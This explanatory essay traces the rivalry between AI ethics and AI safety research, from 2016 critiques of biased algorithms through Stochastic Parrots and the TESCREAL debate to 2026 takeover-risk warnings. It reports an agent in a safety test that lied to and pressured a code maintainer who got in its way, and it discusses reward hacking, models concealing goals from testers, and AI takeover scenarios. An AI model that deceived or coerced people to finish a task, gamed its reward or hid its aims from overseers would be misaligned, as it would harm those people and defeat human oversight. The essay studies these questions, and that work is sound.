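# "AI ethics" versus "AI safety": the dispute over present harms and future risks

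## How the two fields were set apart before 2021

AI ethics and AI safety are two research communities that study how artificial intelligence can do harm and how to prevent it. AI ethics researchers mostly examine systems already in use, and harms such as discrimination, surveillance, exploited labour and decisions nobody is accountable for. AI safety researchers mostly work on keeping advanced AI under human control and on preventing a catastrophe if control fails. Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing theorist, took leave from the University of Texas at Austin in 2022 to work on safety at OpenAI. That November, in a talk to a student club published as *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, he said that "AI safety", "AI ethics" and "AI alignment" sound like "kind of synonyms" to an outsider, but that he had since learned that the ethics and alignment communities "despise each other".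 He compared them to the People's Front of Judea and the Judean People's Front, rival splinter groups in a Monty Python film.

Aaronson used "alignment" to mean roughly what others call the safety community, though strictly the word refers to the task of getting an AI to pursue the goals people want it to. In what he admitted was a radical oversimplification, he described one camp as worrying that current AI is racist and that greedy companies will misuse it, and the other as worrying that a superintelligent AI will kill everyone. He added that the ethics people are almost all on the political left, while the alignment people are often centrists or libertarians. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who retells the anecdote, writes in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024) that the quip is too pointed, though truer than one might wish, and that the fields differ mostly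 in emphasis.

### AI ethics in the 2010s

According to *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026), both fields took shape from the mid-2010s, as organisations began putting AI systems to practical use. Ethics researchers could draw on older studies of how algorithms affect society, and a series of documented harms gave them momentum.

Kate Crawford, then a principal researcher at Microsoft, and the legal scholar Ryan Calo described several of these cases in *There is a blind spot in AI research*, published in Nature in 2016. In a case from 2013, Google searches for first names common among black people were 25% more likely to bring up advertisements for a criminal-records search than searches for names associated with white people. In May 2016, the news organisation ProPublica examined software that American judges use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend.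 The software wrongly flagged black defendants as likely to reoffend almost twice as often as white defendants. Crawford and Calo criticised the lack of an agreed method for assessing how such systems affect people over time, although hospitals and courts already relied on them.

A typical research question from their article is whether predicting crime from past police records leads to over-policing of marginalised communities. Crawford and Calo wanted researchers to go beyond auditing the code and study the history of the police data, ask residents about it, and check who carries the risks. Chicago police used an algorithm to identify the people most likely to be involved in a shooting. A 2016 study found that the method made the police more likely to target those people and did not reduce crime. Crawford and Calo suggested asking whether the police used similar techniques to find officers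 likely to commit misconduct.

Work of this kind needs philosophers, lawyers, sociologists and anthropologists, along with scholars of science and technology studies, who examine how technology and society shape each other. Researchers met early on at a workshop series on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning. Two conferences followed in 2018, the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) and the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES). *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) treats them as the field's two main venues. In 2016, Crawford and Calo were still calling on governments, foundations and companies to invest "much more" in this kind of research.

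### AI safety in the 2010s

AI safety started from a worry about machines that did not yet exist. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces the field to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for decades, and to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the subject to a wide public. In the standard illustration, the owners of a paperclip factory tell a superhumanly intelligent AI to make as many paperclips as possible, and it starts turning the whole solar system into paperclips. The danger comes from the AI's skill at pursuing a carelessly stated goal, not from malice.

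Four terms recur in this literature. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to try to do the most good it can. Longtermism, which is common among effective altruists, is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time.

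Longtermism starts from a principle of equality, though it can look like indifference to people alive now. Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a research organisation, set out the argument that if all lives count equally, then arguably future lives count too, and there could be many more of them than present lives. Even a small chance of an AI that ends civilisation would then deserve attention, whether it is decades or centuries away. In *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Baum called it ironic that the same principle underlies opposition to racial bias. Not everyone in AI safety is a longtermist. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh count the belief that everyone is among the oversimplified stories told about the field.

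Effective altruism gave the young field of AI safety much of its organisation. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, describe a community that spread its ideas through career advice, web forums, forecasts of AI progress, research papers and prize competitions. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a Boston non-profit, chose 37 research teams to share about $7 million (Kumar, 2015, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*). Most of the money came from Elon Musk, who had put up $10 million for the whole programme. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker close to effective altruism, recommended a further $1,186,000. The field never had its own peer-reviewed conference, and its newest work often appears as preprints and blog posts.

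The paper that turned the worry into ordinary machine-learning research came in June 2016 from authors at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, wrote about accidents, by which they meant unintended and harmful behaviour that arises when designers build a system badly. They sorted accidents by what had gone wrong, using an imaginary office-cleaning robot:

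- The designer gave the robot the wrong objective. It knocks over a vase because that lets it clean faster (a negative side effect), or it switches off its own vision so that it finds no mess (reward hacking).
- The objective is right, but checking it is too expensive to do often. The robot should treat a stray sweet wrapper and a stray phone differently, and it cannot ask the owner every time (scalable oversight).
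- The objective is right, and the learning goes wrong. The robot experiments by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket (unsafe exploration), or it carries habits from an office to a factory floor where they are dangerous (distributional shift).

A typical safety question is how to stop a robot from breaking a vase when no one has listed in advance everything it must not break. In "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016), Amodei and colleagues thought that discussing extreme scenarios involving superintelligence could lead to needless and imprecise speculation. They also wrote that they "strongly support" work on fairness and privacy, so the paper shows no sign of a dispute between the two fields.

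A case from the Nature article shows how differently the two fields can treat the same failure. A machine-learning system predicted well which hospital patients would develop complications from pneumonia, but it recommended sending home patients with asthma, who are at high risk. It had learned from records in which these patients rarely appeared among those needing further care, because the hospital had always sent them straight to intensive care. This fits the definition of an accident in *Concrete Problems*, with the fault in the training data. Crawford and Calo also wanted to examine the hospital guidelines and insurance policies that had shaped the records. Roytburg and Miller write that safety researchers often attribute failures to a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers see social and technical systems reproducing old inequities.

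The scope of the term "AI safety" was unsettled, partly by design. David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher and long-time member of the safety community, recalls in *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one* that people adopted the term around 2015. He thinks they did so to make work on existential risk respectable by grouping it with problems like preventing self-driving cars from crashing. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), he and Andrew Critch still maintained that the term should cover any safety issue arising from the use of AI, large or small. On the broadest definition, AI safety includes any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, and therefore all AI ethics work with that aim. Harding and Kirk-Giannini, in *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), find that definition appealing but argue that safety researchers and organisations do not talk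 as if they accepted it.

### The exchange of 2016

In a June 2016 op-ed in the New York Times, *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*, Crawford made a charge that later critics would repeat. She wrote that warnings about superintelligence from people like Musk and Bostrom had drawn millions of dollars and prompted many conferences. She called this hand-wringing "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today", and pointed to sexism and racism in the algorithms that companies and institutions use to categorise people. The loudest voices on superintelligence, she argued, were affluent white men for whom an "artificially intelligent apex predator" was perhaps the biggest threat left, while for people who already faced bias, "the threats are here".

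One complaint is about where attention and money go, and the other is about whose fears count as serious. Crawford and Calo made the first complaint in Nature that October, arguing that fears about future AI were distracting researchers from the risks of deployed systems. They grouped superintelligence with the trolley problem (whom should a driverless car hit if it must hit someone?) as thought experiments that had come to dominate public debate. They granted that thought experiments have value, but did not try to measure how much attention and money these had drawn away from work on deployed systems.

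Baum answered Crawford on 6 October 2016 in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a magazine about threats to humanity. He quoted her line about distraction and conceded that existing AI was nowhere near superintelligent. Baum (2016) argued that debating which concern deserves more attention would make sense if the two were fundamentally distinct, but he thought they were not. He suggested three steps that would help with both. First, AI researchers could come to value benefit to society above technology for its own sake. Second, engineers could work on problems common to present and future machines, such as how to avoid harmful side effects when pursuing a goal. A drone built to kill terrorists should not also kill civilians, and a superintelligence built to trade shares should not attack people. Third, governments could build the expertise to regulate AI, which they lacked partly because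 AI companies paid so well. Baum did not respond to Crawford's complaint about who was doing the talking.

Others were having a similar argument, and many of those impatient with talk of superintelligence were not ethicists. Baum later gathered examples. Among AI researchers, Andrew Ng compared worrying about future AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, and Oren Etzioni suggested that AI more than 25 years away was not worth attention. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell wrote a reply to Etzioni. At events on AI that the White House sponsored in 2016, many speakers wanted to put short-term concerns ahead of AGI. Baum called the two factions "presentists" and "futurists". His presentists included engineers who wanted to build today's systems and left the effects on society to someone else.

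### "Near-term" and "long-term"

The distinction between short-term and long-term concerns is slightly older than the dispute, and at first researchers used it to sort research topics. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark 2016) is an influential early example. This agenda grew out of a 2015 conference and served as the basis for an open letter with more than 8,000 signatures. Its "short-term" priorities included unemployment and inequality, liability for self-driving cars, autonomous weapons, privacy, and verification (methods for proving that software behaves as intended). Its "long-term" priorities were those that would matter if researchers built systems able to learn with human-like breadth and outdo people at most cognitive tasks. Some topics appeared under both headings, such as verification, where the long-term research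 was presented as a continuation of the short-term research.

Krueger remembers people grouping what would later be called AI ethics with work on crash-proof cars as "short-term", although hardly anyone worked on both. The ethics side freely used similar terms for itself. Its 2016 symposium with the White House and New York University, which brought together 100 experts on inequality, labour, ethics and healthcare, was called AI Now. The AI Now Institute describes the government initiative behind the symposium as concerned with AI's impact "in the near-term", and the report that Crawford and others produced that year had "in the Near-Term" in its title.

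The words became more awkward when applied to people. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) point out in *Views on AI aren't binary* that calling someone a near-term researcher can suggest that they are short-sighted. The label is also inaccurate, since bias and inequality will be around for the foreseeable future. Ethics researchers could also hear a real dismissiveness in the phrase, as Baum reports that the "merely near-term" seems trivial from the longtermist point of view.

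The label "long-term" can flatter those who accept it by implying that they see further than others, and Bristow and colleagues object to it partly for that reason. But safety researchers can also take it to mean "not urgent", which is roughly what Ng and Etzioni had said. Krueger complains that the wording "baked in" the assumption that existential risk was far off. That assumption was at least defensible in 2020, because the most respected forecast put the median date for transformative AI three decades away. By 2024 many estimates had fallen below ten years, and Häggström proposed dropping the term because calling something "long-term" invites confusion when leading experts think it may happen this decade.

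The names that stuck, "ethics" and "safety", are not much better. Longtermism is a position in moral philosophy, so the safety side has its own ethics. And if "safety" means only safety from extinction, then, as Bristow and colleagues note, it isn't a safety problem when police wrongly single someone out because of a biased algorithm.

Three positions have come out of this history. Ethics critics, from Crawford in 2016 to the researchers who objected to the 2023 pause letter, hold that talk of future catastrophe draws attention away from harms that AI companies are causing now. Safety researchers such as Häggström answer that the catastrophic risk is real and that work on it need not take away from work on ethics. A third group, including Baum, who proposed a plan in 2018 to reconcile the factions, thinks that dividing the problems into present and future ones was a mistake.

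## The case from AI ethics: present harms, hype and ideology

In September 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led a Google team studying the social effects of AI, asked Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, whether she had written anything on the ethics of large language models. Bender had not, so they wrote a paper together with one of Bender's graduate students and several of Gebru's colleagues. It became the best-known text of the ethics critics. Nobody involved expected a scandal. Simonite (2021) reports in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* that the paper contained no new experiments and that Gebru's co-lead, Margaret Mitchell, thought readers would find it boring.

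### The argument of *Stochastic Parrots*

A language model learns to predict text from other text. BERT, which Google used in its search engine, had 340 million parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Switch-C, from 2021, had 1.57 trillion. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) asked how big is too big for a language model and gave four reasons to slow down.

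Bender and colleagues began with the carbon emissions and financial cost of training language models. An earlier study had estimated that one training procedure emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, while the average person accounts for about 5 tonnes a year. That procedure was an extreme case because it included an automated search for the best network design. Training BERT once took about as much energy as a flight across America. The earlier study also estimated that improving English-to-German translation by 0.1 BLEU, a standard score of translation quality, cost $150,000 in computing. Bender and colleagues were most troubled by who suffers the environmental harm. The Maldives will probably be under water by 2100, and they asked whether it is fair for people there to suffer the climate effects of English models when nobody builds comparable ones in Dhivehi, the local language.

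The second reason concerns the data. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" traces how even a huge collection of web pages becomes less representative of humanity at each stage of its making. OpenAI gathered the training text for GPT-2 by following links posted on Reddit. In a 2016 survey, 67% of Reddit's American users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. For GPT-3, OpenAI filtered a much larger crawl of the web by keeping the pages that most resembled GPT-2's. The makers of another large dataset removed every page containing any of about 400 "bad" words, most of them to do with sex. This removed pornography, but also pages where gay people use some of those words about themselves. Models trained on such text pick up its prejudices. BERT, for example, associated phrases about disabled people with more negative words.

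Third, nobody can check a dataset that is too large to document. The paper called this "documentation debt" and proposed that developers budget for documentation from the start and collect only as much data as they can document.

The last reason gave the paper its name. Language pairs forms (sounds or letters) with meanings, and a model's training data contain only the forms. Bender and colleagues concluded that a language model has no access to meaning and is a "stochastic parrot" that strings words together according to probability. When people read fluent text, they automatically imagine someone who meant it, even when no one did and no one is accountable for whether it is true. The paper gave the example of a Palestinian man who posted "good morning" in Arabic on Facebook. Israeli police arrested him after translation software rendered the post as "attack them" in Hebrew.

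The claim about meaning is the most disputed of the four, and the abilities of later models have made it much harder to defend. The other three do not depend on it. Even the warning about fluency mostly holds without it, since a well-written falsehood can mislead a reader whether or not the system understands the text.

The paper was not aimed at AI safety and became part of the dispute only later. It does not discuss existential risk, alignment or longtermism, and it uses the word "safety" only in a passage about checking models for bias. Several of its recommendations would have suited a safety researcher: imagine in advance how a project might fail, test worst-case behaviour as well as average behaviour, plan for misuse, and find ways to watermark synthetic text. Its complaint about misdirected effort was aimed at researchers chasing high scores on language tests.

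Gebru's impatience with talk of AI takeover predates the paper. In *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)* (Duran, 2026), she recalls asking Elon Musk in 2015 why he feared AI more than climate change. He told her that AI could kill every human and climate change would not. Before joining Google, she also wrote that she was worried about "groupthink, insularity, and arrogance in the AI community", not about machines taking over the world.

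### Gebru's exit from Google

In November 2020 Megan Kacholia, a Google vice-president, ordered Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the Google authors' names from it. The paper had already passed the company's internal review. Kacholia sent a list of its supposed faults to Gebru's manager, with instructions to read it to Gebru but not send it to her. By Gebru's account, one complaint was that the paper was too bleak about the technology. Gebru told MIT Technology Review (2020) that the paper cited 128 works and that she spent Thanksgiving writing a six-page reply to the list. Kacholia responded by asking her to confirm that she had either withdrawn the paper or removed the names.

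On 1 December Gebru offered to take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more transparent process for the future. Otherwise she would leave, after taking time to prepare her team. She also emailed an internal mailing list for women, accusing Google of "silencing marginalized voices". The email, published in Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*, advised colleagues to stop writing internal documents about diversity and think about pressure from outside. The next day Kacholia rejected Gebru's terms and ended her employment at once, citing parts of the email to the list as conduct unfit for a manager. Gebru found out when one of her staff asked whether she had resigned.

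Gebru says that Google fired her. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, told staff that she had offered to resign and that the company had accepted. Fortune (2020) reported both accounts. The emails partly support each side. They show that Gebru had named conditions under which she would leave, but also that Google chose the date and gave her behaviour as a reason, which looks more like a dismissal than a resignation. Dean also said that the paper fell below Google's standard and had not gone through the proper approval process. He objected mainly that one section left out newer work on making models use less energy. The conference accepted the paper anyway. Google fired Mitchell in February 2021, saying that she had taken confidential documents.

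By mid-December 2020 more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 people outside the company had signed a petition in protest. Gebru told MIT Technology Review that she could not see how anyone still expected technology companies to regulate themselves, a view that has shaped her arguments since. She called for independent research, protection for whistleblowers and outside oversight. She later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which takes no direction from technology companies.

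### The pause letter

In late March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. In the text reproduced in Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023), the signatories asked whether machines should take over every job, even the satisfying ones, whether anyone should build minds that could one day "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and whether humanity should risk losing control of civilisation. They did not want "unelected tech leaders" to make such decisions, and they wanted governments to step in if the laboratories would not stop. They also called for new regulators, independent audits, watermarks on synthetic media and legal liability for harm caused by AI.

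The opening sentence said extensive research had shown that AI with "human-competitive intelligence" could pose profound risks to society and humanity. The first note listed some of that research, including *Stochastic Parrots*.

DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* answered the letter calling for an AI pause on 31 March. It agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, noting that its writers had proposed watermarking in 2021, and agreed that unelected technology executives should not make the decisions. But it complained that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed the good ideas and steered attention towards imaginary "powerful digital minds" (quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*). It blamed this on longtermism, which it called a dangerous ideology.

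The authors wanted people to discuss harms that were already happening. Companies exploited workers and took other people's data on a vast scale to build their products. Synthetic media were spreading, reproducing old forms of oppression and polluting the supply of information, and power was becoming concentrated in a few hands. The authors wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and model designs, make clear when people are seeing synthetic media, and take responsibility for their products' output. They also wanted the people most affected to have a say, such as migrants under automated border surveillance, artists whose work companies had taken, and workers traumatised by filtering chatbot output.

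Mitchell made a more practical objection in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, saying it was unclear what counted as "more powerful than GPT4". She added, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." Critics also pointed to the institute's funding from the foundation of Musk, who had signed the letter. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reported that the Musk Foundation gave the institute about $4.2 million in 2021, making it the largest listed donor.

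Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that both short-term and long-term risks deserve to be taken seriously. He added that citing a work implies only that its authors endorse the sentence in question, not the whole letter. This is a poor defence of that citation, because the sentence was about AI with human-competitive intelligence, and Bender and her co-authors had argued that language models understand nothing.

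The claim that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms was also overstated. The letter warned of propaganda and lost jobs, and it called for liability for harm caused by AI. But it did not mention discrimination or the low-paid workers who label data and filter outputs.

*Why They're Worried* (2023), by Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, offers evidence on whether the signatories shared the ideology that the statement attributed to the institute. Struckman and Kupiec contacted about the first hundred people to sign and asked those willing to talk about their motives. Relatively few feared that AI would soon threaten humanity's existence. More worried about how fast Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were racing to release products. Many did not expect a six-month pause to happen, or to achieve much if it did.

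The interviewees were early signatories who chose to respond, so they are not a representative sample of the thousands who signed later. But the interviews are good evidence that an expert could sign without being a longtermist. They also give the critics some support, because people with ordinary worries about competition had signed a text that newspapers read as a warning of the apocalypse.

### TESCREAL

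In November 2022, Gebru published an essay in WIRED called *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'*. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX had collapsed weeks earlier, and its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been a leading donor to effective altruism. Gebru argued that a small group of billionaires had funded both the campaign against dangerous AGI and companies racing to build it, and that their money was drawing talented students towards work on a hypothetical catastrophe.

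She developed the argument with Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, in *The TESCREAL bundle*, which the journal First Monday published in 2024. The acronym covers seven ideologies:

- transhumanism, which favours using technology to enhance human beings
- Extropianism, an especially optimistic branch of transhumanism
- singularitarianism, which looks forward to a sudden leap to superhuman intelligence
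- cosmism, which wants minds to spread through space
- Rationalism, the community that formed around Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing on how to think clearly
- effective altruism
- longtermism

At the event recorded in Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres said the paper used the acronym because people like Nick Bostrom belong to several of these movements at once, and listing them all for every name had become unmanageable. Gebru said she had been interested mainly in eugenics.

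The paper contains a historical argument and an engineering argument, and they are easier to judge apart.

The historical argument starts with the eugenicists of the early twentieth century, who wanted to improve the human stock by controlling who had children. The biologist Julian Huxley, a president of the British Eugenics Society, popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957. Later transhumanists put their hopes in genetic engineering and machines instead of selective breeding, but Gebru and Torres argue that they kept the goal of creating a superior kind of being and the habit of ranking people by intelligence. In their account, AGI is the latest version of that goal, a machine that will bring utopia if the right people build it. They argue that the old prejudices survive in the movement to build AGI, and that talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps companies escape responsibility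 for harming people.

Gebru and Torres's engineering argument does not depend on this history. Engineers test a bridge for a stated load and an electronic component for a stated range of temperatures. AGI has no agreed specification. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* makes this point by comparing AGI developers' own definitions. OpenAI's charter, for example, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". If a product is supposed to do everything, testers cannot know which conditions to test or what counts as a pass. Gebru and Torres conclude that nobody can properly test such a system for safety, and that researchers should build tools for defined tasks.

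Ozy Brennan, a writer from the effective altruist community, replied in the magazine Asterisk with *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* (2024). Brennan allows that the concept is useful to outsiders, because many people in Silicon Valley argue from shared assumptions that they no longer notice. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research indefinitely and the investor Marc Andreessen thinks people will die if AI is delayed, but both assume that AI will shape the whole future and that humanity's descendants may settle the stars. Brennan objects, however, that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as holding all of them. Plenty of effective altruists worry about AI without being transhumanists, so a common origin is weak evidence of what any one of them believes now.

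Brennan's example is also a problem for the engineering argument, at least as a case against AI safety. Yudkowsky wants to stop because nobody knows how to build an AGI that would not kill everyone. Gebru and Torres reach a similar conclusion about building AGI, though his rests on a much higher estimate of what the machine could do. The engineering argument is stronger against the companies, but it can't be quite right as it stands. An open-ended purpose rules out a complete test, but testers can still usefully look for specific dangers, such as help with making a weapon.

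An idea's origins don't settle whether it is true. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also pioneered the statistics of correlation and regression, which ethics researchers use to detect bias in algorithms. Whether people could lose control of an advanced AI depends on the AI and the people running it, not on what Huxley believed. History can still be a reason to look harder at a community's judgement, especially about whose suffering it counts. For that, the critics need evidence from the present or recent past, and they have some. In a 2002 paper on existential risks, Bostrom listed "dysgenic" pressures, meaning that less intelligent people might have more children, although he expected other developments to make the problem moot. This is a fair reason to distrust his sense of what matters, but his arguments about machines still have to be answered on their merits.

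### Marketing and liability in 2026

By autumn 2026 the heads of the AI companies were themselves warning of catastrophe, and critics had adapted their argument in response. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, objected that framing AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption leaves out data centres and AI weapons, while the executives get rich. On 29 September President Trump and a group of executives signed voluntary safety standards at the White House. Two days later Gebru, a winner of that year's Right Livelihood Award, responded in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (Goodman, 2026). She said the companies were marketing unreliable products as "all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" and lobbying to police themselves to avoid being "liable through existing laws". She called this regulatory capture, in which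 an industry gains control over the rules meant to restrain it.

She told The Paper, a Shanghai news site, that talk of extinction both advertises a product's power and shifts blame from the company to the machine (澎湃新闻, *专访｜“随机鹦鹉”论文作者、谷歌前AI伦理负责人格布鲁*, 2026). Her example was a hacking incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI's researchers had trained models to exploit security flaws and then tested them without properly isolating them from the internet. In her view, the models did what they had been trained to do and the scandal was the company's poor security, but people discussed an escaped superintelligence instead.

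The interviewer raised a second case, in which American forces on patrol nearly boarded an ordinary merchant ship because an AI-generated report wrongly said it was carrying nuclear material. An officer caught the error at the last moment. Gebru blamed the story of the "machine god" for persuading people to trust AI systems with such decisions. She thought that companies should answer for selling products for unsuitable uses, and that people should answer for acting on unverified output. She also took the incident as proof that language models are still stochastic parrots. The incident is good evidence that the models are unreliable, but it doesn't show that they lack understanding, because people also make things up.

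Gebru objects even to the phrase "slowing down", because it implies that everyone must follow the same path, whether quickly or slowly. She would rather see small organisations around the world build small models for particular tasks. She also distrusts the outside evaluators that companies invite in. She told 澎湃新闻 that METR, which tests models for dangerous abilities, shares funders and a social circle with the companies it assesses.

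Her account of the companies' motives is hard to test. In November she told Duran that OpenAI and Anthropic had been playing up the danger because they wanted stock market listings and defence contracts, and were now using it as an excuse not to list. Both claims may be true, but a theory that explains the warnings both when companies plan to sell shares and when they hold back would fit almost anything they did. The warnings could also be correct even if the companies profit from them.

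The legal remedy does not require knowing what anyone privately thinks. If a chatbot tells a child something dangerous, Gebru does not want its maker to be able to blame the chatbot. She argues that American law already provides ways to hold companies responsible, and that the voluntary standards give them the privilege of regulating themselves. Liability works well for the harms that she and her co-authors listed in 2023, where an injured person can name the firm responsible. But courts mostly act after the damage is done, so the threat of a lawsuit offers much less protection against a disaster too large for any company to pay for.

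## The case from AI safety, and whether it distracts from present harms

Safety researchers think that a disaster of this size could happen, perhaps soon. Häggström, who wrote that he would like to belong to both fields but his heart is mostly in safety, set out their argument in his 2024 essay. The argument combines a claim about what AI will be able to do with a claim about what goals it will have.

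### The argument step by step

The argument begins with the claim that engineers can build a machine far better than any person at the kinds of thinking needed to take over the world. Häggström reasons that evolution produced the human brain by a crude search, and that it would be bizarre if this search had found the best possible design. Engineers can imitate evolution and also use the brain as a template. He finds the objection that only living things can be intelligent very speculative, and harder to maintain as AI behaves more intelligently.

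It was less clear in 2024 whether it could happen soon. He thought the ability to watch was AI research, because systems that did it as well as people could help build their successors, and progress might then become much faster. In November 2026, Häggström wrote in *Timelines are getting crazy short* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic might be on the verge of this, and that enormous changes could come "within months rather than years".

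The next claim is that nobody knows a reliable way to give such a machine the goals people want it to have. It draws on two ideas from Bostrom and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. According to the orthogonality thesis, almost any goal can go with any level of intelligence, so a brilliant machine's only goal could be to make paperclips. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, very different goals require many of the same steps. A machine built to make paperclips and one built to cure cancer would both do better if nobody could switch them off and they controlled more resources. Both would also have a reason to hide any conflict with their makers until they were strong enough to win, so testing might not reveal the danger.

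Müller and Cannon objected in 2021 that a sufficiently intelligent AI would work out that killing people to make paperclips is wrong. Häggström replied that this confuses facts with values, because the machine might not share the human view of killing. His reply seems right, but the two theses describe an ideal planner with a fixed goal, and a trained language model may not resemble one. Häggström also concedes that the claim about goals is unproven.

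Some evidence about real systems comes from how companies train them. In a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and developers adjust the model to get higher ratings. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and Paul Christiano, who helped to invent the method, regard it as a temporary fix. The method rewards a model for getting high ratings, which it can do without helping anyone.

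Christiano's example was a 2026 test of Anthropic's Claude by the UK AI Security Institute. A Claude agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. When the project's maintainer got in the way, the agent lied and used a fake user to pressure them. The agent was trying to complete a task the testers had given it, so this isn't evidence of a secret plan of its own. Even without such a plan, a system that deceives people who stand in its way is dangerous if it is capable enough to succeed.

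The last step in the argument is what people would lose in an AI takeover. Christiano defined a takeover as a situation in which AI systems "call the shots" and an ordinary person, or even the American president, could no more stop them than an individual could stop the US military. In the lecture quoted in *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he said it was reasonably likely that many people would die. Even if they survived, he thought, humanity would no longer govern itself. There would be no later chance to correct the mistake. The loss would also fall on the people the ethics critics are trying to protect, such as underpaid data workers and migrants under surveillance.

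Someone who rejects longtermism can still accept the safety case if the danger is only years away and its probability is not tiny. Häggström still accepts the longtermist argument but has become less keen to use it in public. He thinks invoking people who may live thousands of years from now is needlessly roundabout when AI could kill everyone alive, and may even make the problem sound less urgent. A 1% chance of killing the roughly eight billion people alive today amounts to 80 million expected deaths. Longtermism matters more if the chance is minute or the danger is centuries off.

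### Christiano's warning

Christiano's estimates of the risk are large. He runs the Alignment Research Center, previously led alignment work at OpenAI, and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. Wells reports that he put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if companies develop AI as fast as they can.

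On a podcast a few days later, Christiano said that the risk of AI takeover over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that he also saw perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year unless the industry slowed down. He expected better ways of grading models to help for the next few generations. But Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, summarises him as thinking that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. The hope is that AI systems will solve the problem themselves while rapidly improving.

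These numbers are one expert's judgement, and nobody can check them against past takeovers because there have been none. Gebru's charge that AI executives' warnings are marketing is difficult to apply here, because Christiano was speaking as a private citizen and wanted companies, including the one he helps to oversee, to stop improving their training algorithms until they could protect them from theft. He thought better security would take at least months, and admitted that few people shared his view.

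The ethics critics could reject any step of the argument, but Häggström complains that they rarely say which one is wrong. He quotes Meredith Whittaker, who called existential risk from AI "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story". Any money spent on reducing that risk is wasted if she is right, but if she is wrong, some loss of attention to other problems might be worth accepting.

### What language models can do

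The most direct reason to reject the argument is that language models only recombine text and so will never be capable enough to be a threat. In 2026 Gebru was still calling them stochastic parrots. Events that year made it very hard to use this phrase as a limit on what the models can do:

- AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month that autumn, as Constantin reports, including solutions to problems that mathematicians had not solved.
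- Researchers used Claude to get into OpenAI's internal code.
- In the British test, a Claude agent changed tactics when a person got in its way.

A system that could only rearrange familiar passages would not solve open problems in mathematics, because it would have no solution to copy. The original argument also concerned models trained only to predict text. Developers now train models further by rewarding them for completing tasks, so text prediction alone no longer describes how they learn.

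The safety argument depends on what a machine can do, and a machine that breaks into someone's computer does the same harm whether or not it understands anything. These results don't settle whether the models understand, and a philosopher can still insist that a proof is only a pattern of symbols to the machine that wrote it.

AI's success in mathematics does not resolve the critics' other complaints. A mathematician or a computer can check a proof line by line, but no comparable check exists for most decisions about whom to hire or arrest, so a system that is good at mathematics may still treat people unfairly. Its ability to prove theorems also does not raise the pay of the workers who label its data. Greater ability may make some present harms worse, since a company with a more capable system can replace more workers and gain more power over everyone else.

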